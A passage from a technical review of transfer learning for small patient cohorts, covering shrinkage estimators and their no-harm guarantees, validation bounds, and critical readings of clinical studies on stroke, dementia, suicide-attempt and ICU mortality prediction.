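All three methods help when the bias is small. The plug-in rule stops helping at a bias of about 1.5 standard errors of D, which Oberst and colleagues call the bias threshold. It does the most harm at nearly three standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to distinguish from noise. When the bias is obvious, the rule gives the source almost no weight and the error returns to the target-only level.

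The lasso correction never returns to that level, because it shrinks even very large observed differences by the full threshold, which leaves a fixed bias. Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in an existing method that thresholds the estimated bias.

The plug-in rule does come with a guarantee of bounded harm. It moves the target average toward the source by

$$\frac{(s^2/n)\,|D|}{D^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

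where SE is the standard error of D. This is largest when |D| equals SE, and even then it is at most half a standard error of the target average. The root-mean-square error can therefore rise by at most half, which means that the squared error is at most 1.5² = 2.25 times the target-only error. Oberst and colleagues prove this bound for any bias, assuming independent estimates with known variances. The bound is loose, since the actual worst case in the table is about 1.24.

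They also compared the plug-in rule with four published alternatives over a wide range of simulated variances, correlations and sample sizes. It had the highest bias threshold every time, and no alternative improved on both its best case and its worst case. They recommend simulating a curve for the specific problem before borrowing. Their example simulated a trial modelled on SPRINT, a blood-pressure trial with 9,361 patients, and an observational study of 100,000. In the simulated observational study, doctors gave intensive treatment more often to patients with a history of kidney disease, which biased the estimated treatment effect. The plug-in rule beat the trial alone as long as kidney disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. With stronger confounding, it did about as well as the trial alone.

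Another benchmark is the error of an analyst who knows how large the bias could be. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, look for the method whose error exceeds this analyst's by the smallest percentage in the worst case. One of their examples uses an unbiased estimate of how an extra newspaper affects voter turnout and a possibly biased estimate with 41% of its variance. The best method's error is at most 44% above the informed analyst's, and a simple soft-thresholding rule's error is at most 46% above it. Choosing between the two estimates with a 5% significance test can give an error 118% above the informed analyst's and 75% above the unbiased estimate's.

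With no bias, the two adaptive methods have 40% to 41% less error than the unbiased estimate. Armstrong and colleagues report 29% to 39% more error than the unbiased estimate when the bias is large, but the formula for soft thresholding gives 24% more with their stated threshold.

### Several coefficients at once

With several coefficients, dominance becomes possible. Suppose the target data give p coefficient estimates b_T, each with independent normal error of variance v, and the source gives estimates b_S. The James–Stein estimator, which Rosenman and colleagues trace in this form to a 1991 paper by Green and Strawderman, is

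$$\hat\beta=b_S+\left(1-\frac{(p-2)\,v}{\lVert b_T-b_S\rVert^2}\right)_{+}(b_T-b_S)$$

The plus sign means that a negative factor becomes zero. With ten coefficients, a noise variance of 1 and a squared distance of 40 between the two sets of estimates, the factor is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8, so the estimator moves every coefficient a fifth of the way from its target estimate towards its source estimate.

We can roughly estimate from the squared distance how much of the difference is noise. Noise alone would produce about 10 on average, one unit for each of the ten coefficients, so if the observed squared distance is 40, about a quarter of it is probably noise. A single squared difference is far too erratic for this estimate, but a sum of ten is much steadier.

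The exact result follows from an identity due to Charles Stein. Replace p − 2 in the formula by any constant a, leave out the plus sign and set v to 1. The total expected error, for a fixed source estimate, is then

$$p-\big[2a(p-2)-a^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\lVert b_T-b_S\rVert^2}\right]$$

The target-only error is p. The bracket is positive for any a between 0 and 2(p − 2), so borrowing lowers the error below p whatever the contrast is. The reduction is largest at a = p − 2. With only one or two coefficients, no positive a guarantees a lower error.

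These are the total errors for ten coefficients with a very large source:

| Squared contrast | Target-only | Direct transfer | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 8.2 |
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 9.8 |

The version with the plus sign does slightly better. The guarantee holds for any centre the analyst picks without looking at the target data, even a vector of zeros or random numbers, so it is not evidence that the source data were useful.

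Suppose the squared target coefficients add up to 10 and the squared contrast is 30. Shrinking toward the source gives an error of 8.2, which is below the unpenalised error of 10, as guaranteed. Shrinking toward zero, which uses no source data, gives an error of 6.2, so shrinking toward the source counts as negative transfer under the stricter definition.

### The theorem for data-enriched regression

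Chen and colleagues prove dominance for a method closer to ordinary practice, a weighted average of the two least-squares fits. Let G be the average squared gap between the two fitted models' predictions for the people in the target cohort. The weight on the target fit is

$$\hat\omega=\frac{G+h}{G+h+p\,\hat\sigma^2/n}$$

where σ̂² is the estimated noise variance in the target and h is an allowance for random error in the source, which can be zero. The theorem states that this average has a lower expected squared prediction error in the target than the target fit alone, for all true coefficients and any contrast. Its assumptions are:

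- The model has at least five coefficients, counting the intercept.
- The target cohort has at least ten more people than coefficients.
- Both regressions are linear with the same predictors, and neither has redundant ones.
- The errors are independent and normal, with constant variance within each cohort.
- The analyst treats the predictor values as fixed, and measures error over the target cohort's own mix of predictors.

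The distribution of the predictors and the noise variance may differ between the source and the target. Fewer than ten spare people are needed as the model grows. According to the proof, four are enough with ten coefficients.

The guarantee requires at least five coefficients instead of three because this weight shrinks more strongly than James–Stein does. When the models are far apart, it acts like the general formula with a = p, and p is below 2(p − 2) only if p is greater than 4.

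The methods that borrowed best in practice lack a proof that they do no harm. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues with ten coefficients and no contrast, James–Stein had about twice the error of a penalty tuned by corrected AIC. The theorem doesn't cover the corrected AIC method, the version of the weight that subtracts the full expected noise from G, logistic or Cox models, or a comparison with ridge regression.

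### A lower total can hide a worse coefficient

Dominance applies to the sum of the squared errors, so the error of a single coefficient can still rise. Suppose nine of the ten coefficients are identical in the two cohorts and the tenth differs by 5.5 standard errors, which makes the squared contrast about 30. James–Stein lowers the expected squared error of each of the nine from 1 to 0.63 but raises that of the tenth from 1 to 2.55. The total still falls from 10 to 8.2.

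If the tenth coefficient belongs to a marker for a subgroup, such as patients on dialysis, borrowing can worsen predictions for those patients, for whom the source is least relevant, while improving predictions on average across the cohort.

As with the intercept, an analyst who suspects this coefficient in advance can leave it out of the shrinkage. Doing so here lowers the total error from 8.2 to 3. The guarantee still holds, because it covers any group of three or more coefficients, provided the analyst chooses the group before looking at the differences.

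When some coefficients are noisier than others, one estimator that Rosenman and colleagues review keeps the guarantee for the plain sum of squared errors, but it does so by pulling the precisely estimated coefficients toward the source estimates by a larger fraction than the noisy ones. The best weights would do the reverse, because the noisy coefficients benefit most from the source.

### Divide-and-shrink

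Most of these results need the same regression in both cohorts. Wang and Lin (2026), in *Divide-and-shrink*, extend dominance to a more awkward situation that is common in medicine, where the source is a published table of estimates, perhaps from a model with fewer predictors. Their method, dShrink, has four steps:

1. Fit the model of interest to the target cohort, which gives the estimate b_T.
2. Fit the published model to the target cohort too, and take the difference between the result and the published estimates.
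3. Use this difference to divide b_T into two independent parts that add up to it. One is the calibrated estimate b_C, which would be the best combination of the two cohorts if they did not differ. The other is the remainder, r, which averages zero if they don't differ.
4. Shrink each part toward zero by its own factor and add the results:

$$\hat\beta=\left(1-\frac{c_1}{\lVert b_C\rVert^2}\right)_{+}b_C+\left(1-\frac{c_2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right)_{+}r$$

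For each part, the constant c is the sum of the variances of its coefficients minus twice the largest variance, or zero if that is negative. (With correlated estimates, the largest variance is the one in the noisiest direction. The analyst can also weight the errors, for example to measure the accuracy of predictions instead of coefficients.)

Suppose the two cohorts are the same size, the same ten-coefficient model is fitted to each, and every coefficient estimate has variance 1. Then b_C is the average of the two sets of estimates and r is half their difference. Both have a variance of 0.5 per coefficient, so both constants are 5 − 1 = 4. If the squared distance between the estimates is 40, the squared length of r is 10 and the method keeps 60% of r. If the squared length of b_C is 20, it keeps 80% of b_C. The result is 0.7 times the target estimate plus 0.1 times the source estimate.

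James–Stein would give weights of 0.8 and 0.2 here. The weights in dShrink need not add up to 1, because dShrink also shrinks the estimate toward zero, which helps when the true effects are weak. As the source grows, b_C becomes so precise that its constant goes to zero. With the same model in both cohorts and a very large source, dShrink is James–Stein shrinkage toward the source.

Wang and Lin prove that if the estimates are normal and their variances known, the total error never exceeds the target-only error, and it is strictly lower if at least one constant is positive. A constant is zero when twice the largest variance exceeds the sum of all the variances. For example, if nine variances are 1 and the tenth is 10, they add up to 19, but twice the largest is 20. If this happens in both parts, the method returns the target-only estimate, so it does no harm but gains nothing. The coefficient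 of a rare diagnosis code could easily have such a large variance in a small cohort.

The theorem holds in the limit of a large target cohort when variances are estimated, or when the model's estimates are only approximately normal, as in logistic regression. A target cohort with 20 events is far from that limit. The theory also does not cover lasso and other penalised estimates, so it excludes most models with more coefficients than people.

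Wang and Lin tested the method on US records of infant deaths. The target was about 50,000 births to Southeast Asian mothers. About 0.4% of the babies died, which left only some 200 deaths for fitting a logistic regression with 25 predictors. The sources were births to Black and to White mothers, more than three million in all. Wang and Lin drew 200 samples from these records and treated the target-only estimate from the full data as the truth.

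| Method | Error relative to target-only |
|---|---|
| Calibrated estimate without shrinkage | 89% |
| Data-enriched logistic regression | 101% |
| Tian and Feng's method | 71% |
| ISEDI, another shrinkage method | 67% |
| dShrink | 54% |

This is a large gain, but the target-only model had no penalty. With about eight deaths per predictor, ridge regression on the target cohort alone would probably have improved on that model too, so the table does not show how much of the 46% reduction required the source data.

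### Guarantees for large samples

A guarantee that a method's error falls at the same rate as the target-only error does not rule out harm. Wang and Lin note that many estimates of a single quantity share the same rate of convergence but differ substantially in accuracy. For example, discarding half the target cohort doubles the variance whether the cohort has 100 people or 100,000, yet the error still falls at the same rate as the cohort grows. Trans-Lasso's protection against misleading sources has this limitation because it holds only up to constant factors.

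Some large-sample guarantees do compare the errors themselves. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, estimate an average outcome in the target population, such as the share of patients who have a complication. They have n target people with known outcomes, a larger number U whose outcomes are unknown, and a source model f. A basic version of the estimate is

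$$\bar y+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unknown}}-\bar f_{\text{known}}\right)$$

where ȳ is the average known outcome and the other two terms are the model's average predictions in the two groups. Both groups come from the target population, so any bias in the source model cancels on average. The impossibility argument does not apply because there is no unknown bias left to estimate.

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r²/(1 + n/U) times the variance of ȳ, where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If r is 0.6, n is 100 and U is 10,000, the variance falls by 36%. If the predictions are uncorrelated with the outcomes, the best λ is zero and the estimate is simply ȳ.

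Vadlamani and colleagues also adapt the source model to the target data and give the original predictions and the correction separate weights. Setting both weights to zero gives ȳ, so in large samples the best weights cannot do worse than ȳ. This holds even if the correction is wrong, provided it converges as the data grow. In a small cohort, estimating the weights adds variance. With 100 normally distributed outcomes, many unlabelled people and useless predictions, estimating two weights would raise the variance by about 2%.

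The guarantee applies to the population average, not to the prediction for any one patient. It could help a clinic set the baseline risk, but not decide whether the source model's coefficients suit its patients.

### What validation can promise

The last kind of guarantee applies to almost any model. An analyst fits M candidates, one of them target-only, scores them on m held-out target people and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Suppose each person's loss lies between 0 and 1, as a squared error in predicted risk does. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that one candidate's average loss is more than ε from its true expected loss is at most 2exp(−2mε²). For all M candidates together, the chance is at most M times that. Setting this equal to δ gives

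$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is then within ε of the truth. The chosen model's true loss is at most its score plus ε. Its score is no higher than that of the truly best candidate, which is at most that candidate's true loss plus ε. Putting these together,

$$R_{\text{chosen}}\le R_{\text{best}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2m}}$$

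Adding candidates increases the allowance only slightly, because M appears only inside a logarithm. Having few people in the validation set increases it much more. With two candidates, 100 people and δ = 5%, the allowance is 0.30. For an outcome with a 10% risk, predicting 10% for everybody has an expected loss of only 0.09, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 would take about 88,000 people.

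The bound covers the worst case, and the typical increase in loss is far smaller. Suppose two candidates have true losses that differ by g, and the observed difference is roughly normal with standard error SE. The analyst picks the worse one with probability Φ(−g/SE), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The average increase in loss is g times that probability, which is never more than about 0.17 SE. It stays this small because a wrong choice adds only g to the loss and becomes less likely as g grows.

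In the earlier regression example with 300 target and 200 source observations, pooling lowered the excess error by 0.023. Validating on 100 extra people estimated this difference with a standard error of about 0.03. The analyst would therefore pick the worse model 22% of the time, which would raise the average excess error by 0.005.

The loss is larger when those 100 people have to come out of the 300. The target-only model then has 200 observations, and its excess error doubles to 0.25. Pooling with the same 200 source observations gives 0.143, so validation would nearly always be right to pick pooling, and the guarantee would hold. But 0.143 is still higher than the 0.125 that the target-only model would have reached with all 300 people. Refitting the chosen method to the whole cohort recovers most of this loss, although the bound does not strictly apply to the refitted model.

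An analyst can also use validation to limit the chance of harm directly, by keeping the target-only model unless the borrowing model outperforms it by at least 1.64 standard errors. This holds the chance of adopting a worse model to about 5%. In the example with 100 extra people, however, the analyst would adopt the better, pooled model only 19% of the time.

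## How well has adaptation worked for small patient groups?

Adaptation has usually ranked patients in small groups somewhat better than a target-only model, typically raising the C-index or AUC by 0.02 to 0.04. The gains have been largest in groups with very few cases of the outcome. However, several of the comparisons use a target-only model without a penalty, which exaggerates the benefit of adaptation. In some hospitals and diagnosis groups, the adapted model did worse than the target-only model.

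### Sharing risk patterns across nine outcomes

CORE-Cox, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses data on other outcomes as well as data from a larger cohort. Stroke, heart failure and type 2 diabetes share many risk factors, so data on one can help estimate the coefficients for another.

The method collects the coefficients in a matrix B, with a row for each predictor and a column for each outcome. The first step fits the Cox models for all outcomes together in the source cohort, under the constraint

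$$\hat B_S=UV^\top$$

Each column of U is a pattern of risk-factor effects, and V holds the strength of each pattern in each outcome. The number of patterns is the rank. Suppose there are two patterns, and smoking has a value of 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If stroke follows the first pattern with strength 1 and the second with strength 0.5, the coefficient of smoking for stroke is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. With 20 predictors and nine outcomes, separate models would need 180 coefficients, while two shared patterns need 2 × (20 + 9) = 58 numbers.

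The second step keeps the source matrix fixed and uses only the target data to estimate a matrix of corrections, Θ, under a penalty:

$$\hat B_T=\hat B_S+\hat\Theta$$

This is the same kind of penalised correction as before, applied to nine outcomes.

The shared patterns probably help most with outcomes that are rare even in the source cohort. For common outcomes, a source cohort of 150,093 people already gives precise coefficients, and the main remaining source of error is the difference between the cohorts. The constraint that outcomes share patterns can also add bias if one outcome has risk factors that the others lack.

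Yu and colleagues compared CORE-Cox with seven other models:

| Model | Data | Shares patterns across outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, no penalty | Target | No |
| Cox with lasso | Target | No |
| Cox with ridge | Target | No |
| Low-rank model | Target | Yes |
| Direct transfer of a low-rank model | Source | Yes |
| Pooled low-rank model | Both | Yes |
| Single-outcome correction | Source, then target | No |
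| CORE-Cox | Source, then target | Yes |

Comparing CORE-Cox with single-outcome correction isolates the benefit of sharing patterns across outcomes. Comparing it with lasso and ridge measures its benefit over a penalised model fitted to a clinic's own data.

### Results in two Asian cohorts

In UK Biobank, the target cohort was the 2,534 participants of Asian background. The second setting was MIMIC-IV, the Boston intensive-care database, where the source cohort was 15,997 patients recorded as White and the target cohort was 672 recorded as Asian. Both settings had nine outcomes, including type 2 diabetes, stroke, heart failure and death.

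Yu and colleagues used nested cross-validation with five outer and four inner folds, repeated with 100 random seeds. In MIMIC-IV, they therefore trained each model on about 538 target patients and tested it on about 134.

| | UK Biobank | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Mean C-index, unpenalised Cox | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| Mean C-index, CORE-Cox | 0.766 | 0.658 |
| Outcomes where CORE-Cox beat unpenalised Cox | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
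| Event rate in the 15% at highest predicted risk, relative to average | 3.16 | 1.85 |

The last row means that the top 15% contained about 47% of the events in UK Biobank and 28% in MIMIC-IV. The UK Biobank gains were particularly large for stroke and non-alcoholic fatty liver disease.

Stroke was the only outcome in MIMIC-IV for which CORE-Cox did not beat unpenalised Cox. Yu and colleagues suggest that the target cohort had too few strokes, or that stroke in intensive care depends on acute physiology that the shared patterns do not capture.

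Pooling or direct transfer did worse than target-only fitting for some outcomes, including hypertensive chronic kidney disease in MIMIC-IV and multimorbidity and type 2 diabetes in UK Biobank. CORE-Cox improved the identification of high-risk patients most for these outcomes.

For every outcome in UK Biobank, CORE-Cox had a higher mean C-index than the other seven models, including penalised Cox and single-outcome correction. The main text gives no C-index for these two models, so the size of the gain over either is unclear. For MIMIC-IV, the main text compares CORE-Cox directly only with unpenalised Cox.

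The tuning may also have disadvantaged the penalised Cox models. Yu and colleagues chose penalties by the C-index averaged over the nine outcomes. If each method therefore used a single penalty for all nine, that penalty would have been too weak for the rarest outcomes or too strong for the most common. The C-index is also an imprecise guide for tuning ridge, because shrinking every coefficient by the same factor does not change it.

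The gains are also uncertain. If 60 of the 672 MIMIC-IV patients had a given outcome, a C-index of 0.628 would have a standard error of about 0.04. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their C-indices would have a standard error of 0.018, so a gain of 0.030 for that outcome would not be significant at the 5% level. Repeating the analysis with 100 seeds does not reduce this uncertainty. Gains in eight of nine outcomes are weaker evidence than eight independent gains, because every comparison uses the same patients and outcomes such as multimorbidity overlap with the others.

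### Intervals and outcome definitions

In simulations with known coefficients, the 95% confidence intervals from CORE-Cox contained the true value 92.9% of the time and had an average width of 0.273. Those from target-only Cox contained it 94.1% of the time and had an average width of 0.477. An unpenalised model would need about three times as many target patients to get intervals as narrow as those of CORE-Cox.

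Average coverage can hide poor coverage of the coefficients that differ between the cohorts. For example, 95% coverage for nine tenths of the coefficients and 74% for the rest would also average 92.9%. These simulations also can't establish coverage in real patients, whose true coefficients are unknown. For fatty liver disease in UK Biobank, CORE-Cox gave narrower intervals than target-only Cox, and its estimates often fell between the source and target values. But any shrinkage toward the source tends to produce that pattern, whether or not it improves accuracy.

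The MIMIC-IV outcomes are diagnosis codes from a hospital stay, not new diseases. A patient with a code for type 2 diabetes probably had the disease before admission. The time to the event is the time until the hospital recorded the code, which is the length of stay if the code carries the discharge date. A better C-index in these data may partly reflect better prediction of when hospitals record diagnoses.

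In UK Biobank, follow-up began for all participants on 11 March 2011, the average date on which they answered a dietary questionnaire, so some answered it after follow-up had started. Both analyses left out people with missing predictors, whose outcomes may be harder to predict.

Yu and colleagues caution that "Asian" is a coarse category that is not biologically homogeneous. A correction fitted to the whole group may work poorly for some members, and the average C-index would not show this. All the test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so the study does not show how CORE-Cox would perform at another hospital or in later years.

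CORE-Cox produced only rankings in these tests. Yu and colleagues did not check calibration, and they say the method needs further evaluation before anyone uses it to estimate absolute risks or make clinical decisions.

Like Bastani's correction, CORE-Cox would let a hospital share its model without sharing patient records. COMMUTE, a 2022 method, addresses the same problem for several hospitals. Each hospital sends its fitted model, and the target site estimates a correction to each one. The site then uses the corrected models to generate artificial patients, adds them to its own data, and trains a final model on the combined set.

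### How much would a penalty alone achieve?

The lung cancer study by Wang and colleagues compares adaptation with ridge, which the main text on CORE-Cox does not. With 100 training patients from the OAK trial, of whom about 60 died, their best adapted model had an integrated Brier score 8.1% lower than unpenalised Cox but only 4.3% lower than ridge. Penalising the target-only model therefore achieved about half of the improvement without any source data.

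The advantage over ridge fell to 1.9% with 200 training patients. With about 680, the scores were almost identical, at 0.1969 for an adapted model, 0.1972 for unpenalised Cox and 0.1975 for ridge. Even adaptation as limited as recalibrating a ridge model from the earlier POPLAR trial gave a small gain with 100 training patients, scoring 0.2106 compared with 0.2126 for target-only ridge.

In their simulations, adaptation again accounted for about half of the total improvement. With 300 target and 3,000 source patients, a ridge penalty reduced the error of a target-only spline model from 0.264 to 0.192, and adapting a neural network from the source reduced it by a further 0.069. With 1,000 source patients, the adapted network no longer beat target-only ridge, although an adapted spline model still did. With 300 source patients, the source model was badly estimated and caused clear negative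 transfer. The adapted network's error was 0.402, compared with 0.253 for a target-only model without a penalty.

A penalty might account for less of the gain from CORE-Cox. Ridge mainly corrects predicted risks that are too spread out, which improves the Brier score but not necessarily the C-index. Ridge alone removed most of the overfitting in OAK with 100 training patients, where the median calibration slope was 0.46 for unpenalised Cox, 0.90 for ridge and 0.97 for the adapted model.

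### Dementia in three ethnic groups

The dementia study by Kim and colleagues also has a comparator that appears to be unpenalised. They fitted separate models to Black, Hispanic and White Americans aged 70 or over who answered the survey themselves, and a fourth model to people of any group for whom a relative or carer answered. Each model borrowed information from a larger sample of the same group, so the Black and Hispanic models did not borrow from White participants.

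The source and target data differed in how they defined dementia. In the source data, a person counted as having dementia if the Hurd model, a published formula, gave a probability above 0.5, whereas the target data used a detailed cognitive assessment.

Although the source cohort had 6,630 participants, its labels hold no information about dementia beyond the formula that produced them, because the formula uses the same predictors as the new models. The adapted model is in effect a correction to that formula. The formula's developers fitted it to data from an earlier study in which 856 people had clinical assessments.

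This table compares the adapted model with the local refit of the Hurd model:

| Group | Dementia cases | Brier score: refit | Brier score: adapted | AUC: refit | AUC: adapted | Slope: refit | Slope: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 18 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| White | 155 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
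| Answered by others | 97 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Adaptation helped most in the two groups with the fewest cases. In the White group, Brier score and AUC improved very little, and the calibration slope was slightly worse than the refit's. For reference, assigning every Black participant the group's average risk would give a Brier score of about 0.068.

Kim and colleagues do not mention a penalty in the refit. A ridge model fitted to the same target data would probably have had much better slopes, so the study does not show how much of the improvement in the Black and Hispanic groups required the source data.

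The abstract also describes the comparator as the best previously reported algorithm, but the scores it gives for that algorithm are those of the refit. This changes the apparent gain in the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many of the people flagged at different thresholds really have the condition. Among Black participants, the adapted model scored 0.52, the refit 0.39 and the published Hurd model 0.46, so the gain over existing algorithms was 0.06 rather than 0.13. Among Hispanic participants, the adapted model scored 0.61 and the best published models 0.41, a larger gain than the abstract suggests.

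### Suicide risk in 27 hospitals

*Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer comparator, a target-only lasso with a cross-validated penalty. The study covers 636,758 patients aged 18 to 64 at 27 Connecticut hospitals and predicts who will attempt suicide in the following year. Each hospital served in turn as the target, with the others as possible sources. The median hospital had 19,395 patients but only 65 attempts, with a range of 12 to 362 attempts across hospitals.

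The method, Trans-GLMC, adds a step to Tian and Feng's screened correction:

1. Screen the other hospitals and keep those that improve predictions for held-out target patients.
2. Fit a lasso at each hospital and group the hospitals whose coefficients are similar.
3. Fit one model to the target and all the hospitals that passed the screen.
4. Correct this model using the target and the hospitals in its own group.
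5. Correct the result again using the target alone.

The extra correction in step 4 can detect smaller differences because it uses more data. If a group has nine times as many patients as the target alone, the penalty can be a third as strong. The grouping is less reliable because it uses coefficients estimated from each hospital alone. Yin and colleagues prove that it is very likely to find the true groups if the gaps between them are large enough compared with the errors in those coefficients. A hospital with 12 attempts cannot estimate its coefficients well, so the condition may not hold there.

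The study tested each method on a random fifth of the target hospital's patients and repeated this ten times. One competing method keeps the screen but replaces the grouping with a weighted average of several corrected models, as in Trans-Lasso.

| Method | Median AUC | Hospitals where it did worse than target-only |
|---|---|---|
| Target-only lasso | 0.753 | – |
| Corrected, no groups | 0.782 | 5 of 27 |
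| Weighted average of corrected models | 0.795 | 4 of 27 |
| Corrected, with groups | 0.796 | 2 of 27 |

Borrowing therefore helped at most hospitals, even against a tuned comparator, and its losses were small. The version without groups lowered the AUC by 0.001 to 0.010 at the five hospitals where it did worse. The grouped version lowered it from 0.850 to 0.845 at hospital 8 and from 0.753 to 0.744 at hospital 23. These losses are smaller than the typical variation between random splits, so some could be due to chance.

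Grouping had little advantage over the weighted average. It gave a higher AUC at 15 hospitals, a lower one at 11 and the same at one. It also did worse than the ungrouped correction at six hospitals. Its theoretical guarantee against doing worse than the ungrouped correction holds only up to a constant factor and applies to coefficient error, not AUC.

The largest gains were at hospitals where the lasso failed. At hospital 27, which had 15 attempts, the grouped method raised the AUC from 0.442 to 0.759. At hospital 6, which had 13 attempts, the lasso's AUC was exactly 0.5 in all ten splits because it gave every patient the same risk. The grouped method raised it only to 0.568, and Yin and colleagues do not consider models for such hospitals ready for use.

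A lasso can drop every predictor when cases are this rare, whereas ridge keeps them all with small coefficients. A previous suicide attempt had a positive coefficient in the adapted models of all 27 hospitals, so a ridge model fitted only to hospital 6's data, which the study did not include, might well have had some predictive value.

However, even the target-only lasso probably benefited from other hospitals' data. Yin and colleagues chose one list of diagnosis codes for all 27 hospitals by testing each code against the outcome. If they pooled the hospitals for these tests, as seems likely, the list already reflected which codes matter at the other hospitals. This would make the further benefit of borrowing look smaller. The description also suggests that they chose the codes before setting aside the test patients, which would make every model's score somewhat optimistic.

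Results at single hospitals are very noisy, since a test set at hospital 27 contains about three patients who attempted suicide. The grouped method can even improve one score while worsening another. At hospital 18, it raised the AUC from 0.674 to 0.805 but lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 4.5% to 2.9%. At hospital 23, the AUC fell but the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 3.8% to 9.6%.

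The practical effect is modest. At the median hospital, with a threshold that correctly clears 95% of patients who do not attempt suicide, the grouped method found 38% of those who do, compared with 32% for the target-only lasso. About one in 37 patients flagged by the grouped method attempted suicide within the year, compared with one in 48 for the lasso. Yin and colleagues stress that the usefulness of such models depends on calibration at each hospital, but do not report that calibration.

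### Predicted risks in intensive care

In Xu, Maity and Dubin's *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025), adaptation seems to help most with calibration. They predicted death in hospital for 50,380 patients from the US database eICU, divided into 17 diagnosis groups of 596 to 8,512 patients. Each group was a target, and the source was all 17 groups together.

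They built one source model with a lasso logistic regression and another with boosted trees, then used a lasso to correct each for every diagnosis group. The study compares these with target-only models and with the uncorrected source models, using three-fold cross-validation. It gives discrimination scores against the target-only models for four of the groups. Two of them are shown here, the smallest of the four (labelled ARF, probably acute renal failure) and the largest, sepsis:

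| Group and model type | AUC: target-only | AUC: source | AUC: adapted | Precision–recall: target-only | Precision–recall: source | Precision–recall: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF, regression | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| ARF, boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Sepsis, regression | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Sepsis, boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

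In the ARF group, which had 954 patients and 75 deaths, borrowing improved the AUC, but nearly all of the gain came from the source model rather than the correction. With regression, the correction lowered the precision–recall score to 0.35, below the target-only model's 0.41. That score had a standard deviation of 0.21 across the three test folds, so at least one fold probably scored very poorly. In the sepsis group, which had 1,363 deaths, borrowing made almost no difference.

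Xu and colleagues conclude that adaptation consistently outperforms target-only models, but the ARF result contradicts this for one of the two model types. They do not describe how they tuned the target-only models, so those models may not be strong comparators. The published scores also omit the groups with the fewest deaths, such as heart valve disease (31 deaths), where a target-only model should perform worst. Their simulation compares adaptation only with the source model and the true model, so it cannot detect negative transfer.

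The adapted models generally gave better-calibrated risks than the source models. Death rates ranged from 1.7% after coronary bypass surgery to 22.1% after cardiac arrest, and a model for all patients can easily overestimate or underestimate the baseline risk in one group. But Xu and colleagues recalibrated the adapted models within each diagnosis group, and the source models only once, on all the patients together. The better calibration may therefore come from refitting the intercept and slope in each group rather than from the penalised correction. A source model with the same local recalibration would have been a fairer comparator.

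## Do pretrained neural networks face the same problem?

Pretrained neural networks can also predict worse in a small cohort than a model trained on that cohort alone. They carry over patterns learned from the source population, and patterns that do not fit the target population add bias. On patient records, fine-tuned networks have usually outperformed the same networks trained from scratch, but a plain Cox regression has sometimes outperformed both.

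### Three ways to reuse a network

A neural network passes the predictors through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The outputs of the next-to-last layer are the network's features, and the last layer is an ordinary regression on those features.

The cheapest way to borrow is to freeze the features and fit only a new last layer to the target data, which is called linear probing. Let φ(x) be the p features of a person with predictors x. The true relation in the target cohort then splits into two parts:

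$$f(x)=w^\top\varphi(x)+r(x)$$

Here w holds the best possible weights and r is the part that no weighting of the features can reproduce. The variance of the fitted weights falls as the target cohort grows, but the average of r² does not. This average is large when the target outcome depends on information that the source outcome did not, because pretraining did not require the network to keep that information.

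Fine-tuning a network adjusts the weights in all its layers. In linear regression with uncorrelated predictors, t gradient steps of size η shrink the gap between coefficient j and its target-only estimate to a fraction (1 − ηvⱼ)ᵗ of its starting value, where vⱼ is the predictor's variance in the target cohort. Bias from the source therefore remains mostly in the coefficients of predictors that vary little in the target cohort. With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, 0.5% of the gap remains for a predictor with variance 1, but 61% remains for one with variance 0.1. Stopping early acts like a ridge penalty on the contrast between source and target coefficients, while training for longer brings back the variance of a target-only model. In a network the features change too, so fine-tuning can recover information that the source network discarded, but it has to estimate many more weights.

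A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, predicts outcomes for new people without changing its weights. Its input is a table of people with known outcomes, called the context, and the predictors of the new people. An analyst who puts source and target records into the same context is pooling them, and Lin and Li (2026) point out in *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* that these models assume all the records come from one population. The context is also limited in size. Lin and Li give TabPFN's limit as 100,000 table cells, counting the people to be predicted. With 20 predictors, that is 5,000 people, far fewer than the 150,093 in the UK Biobank source cohort, although newer versions accept up to 50,000 records.

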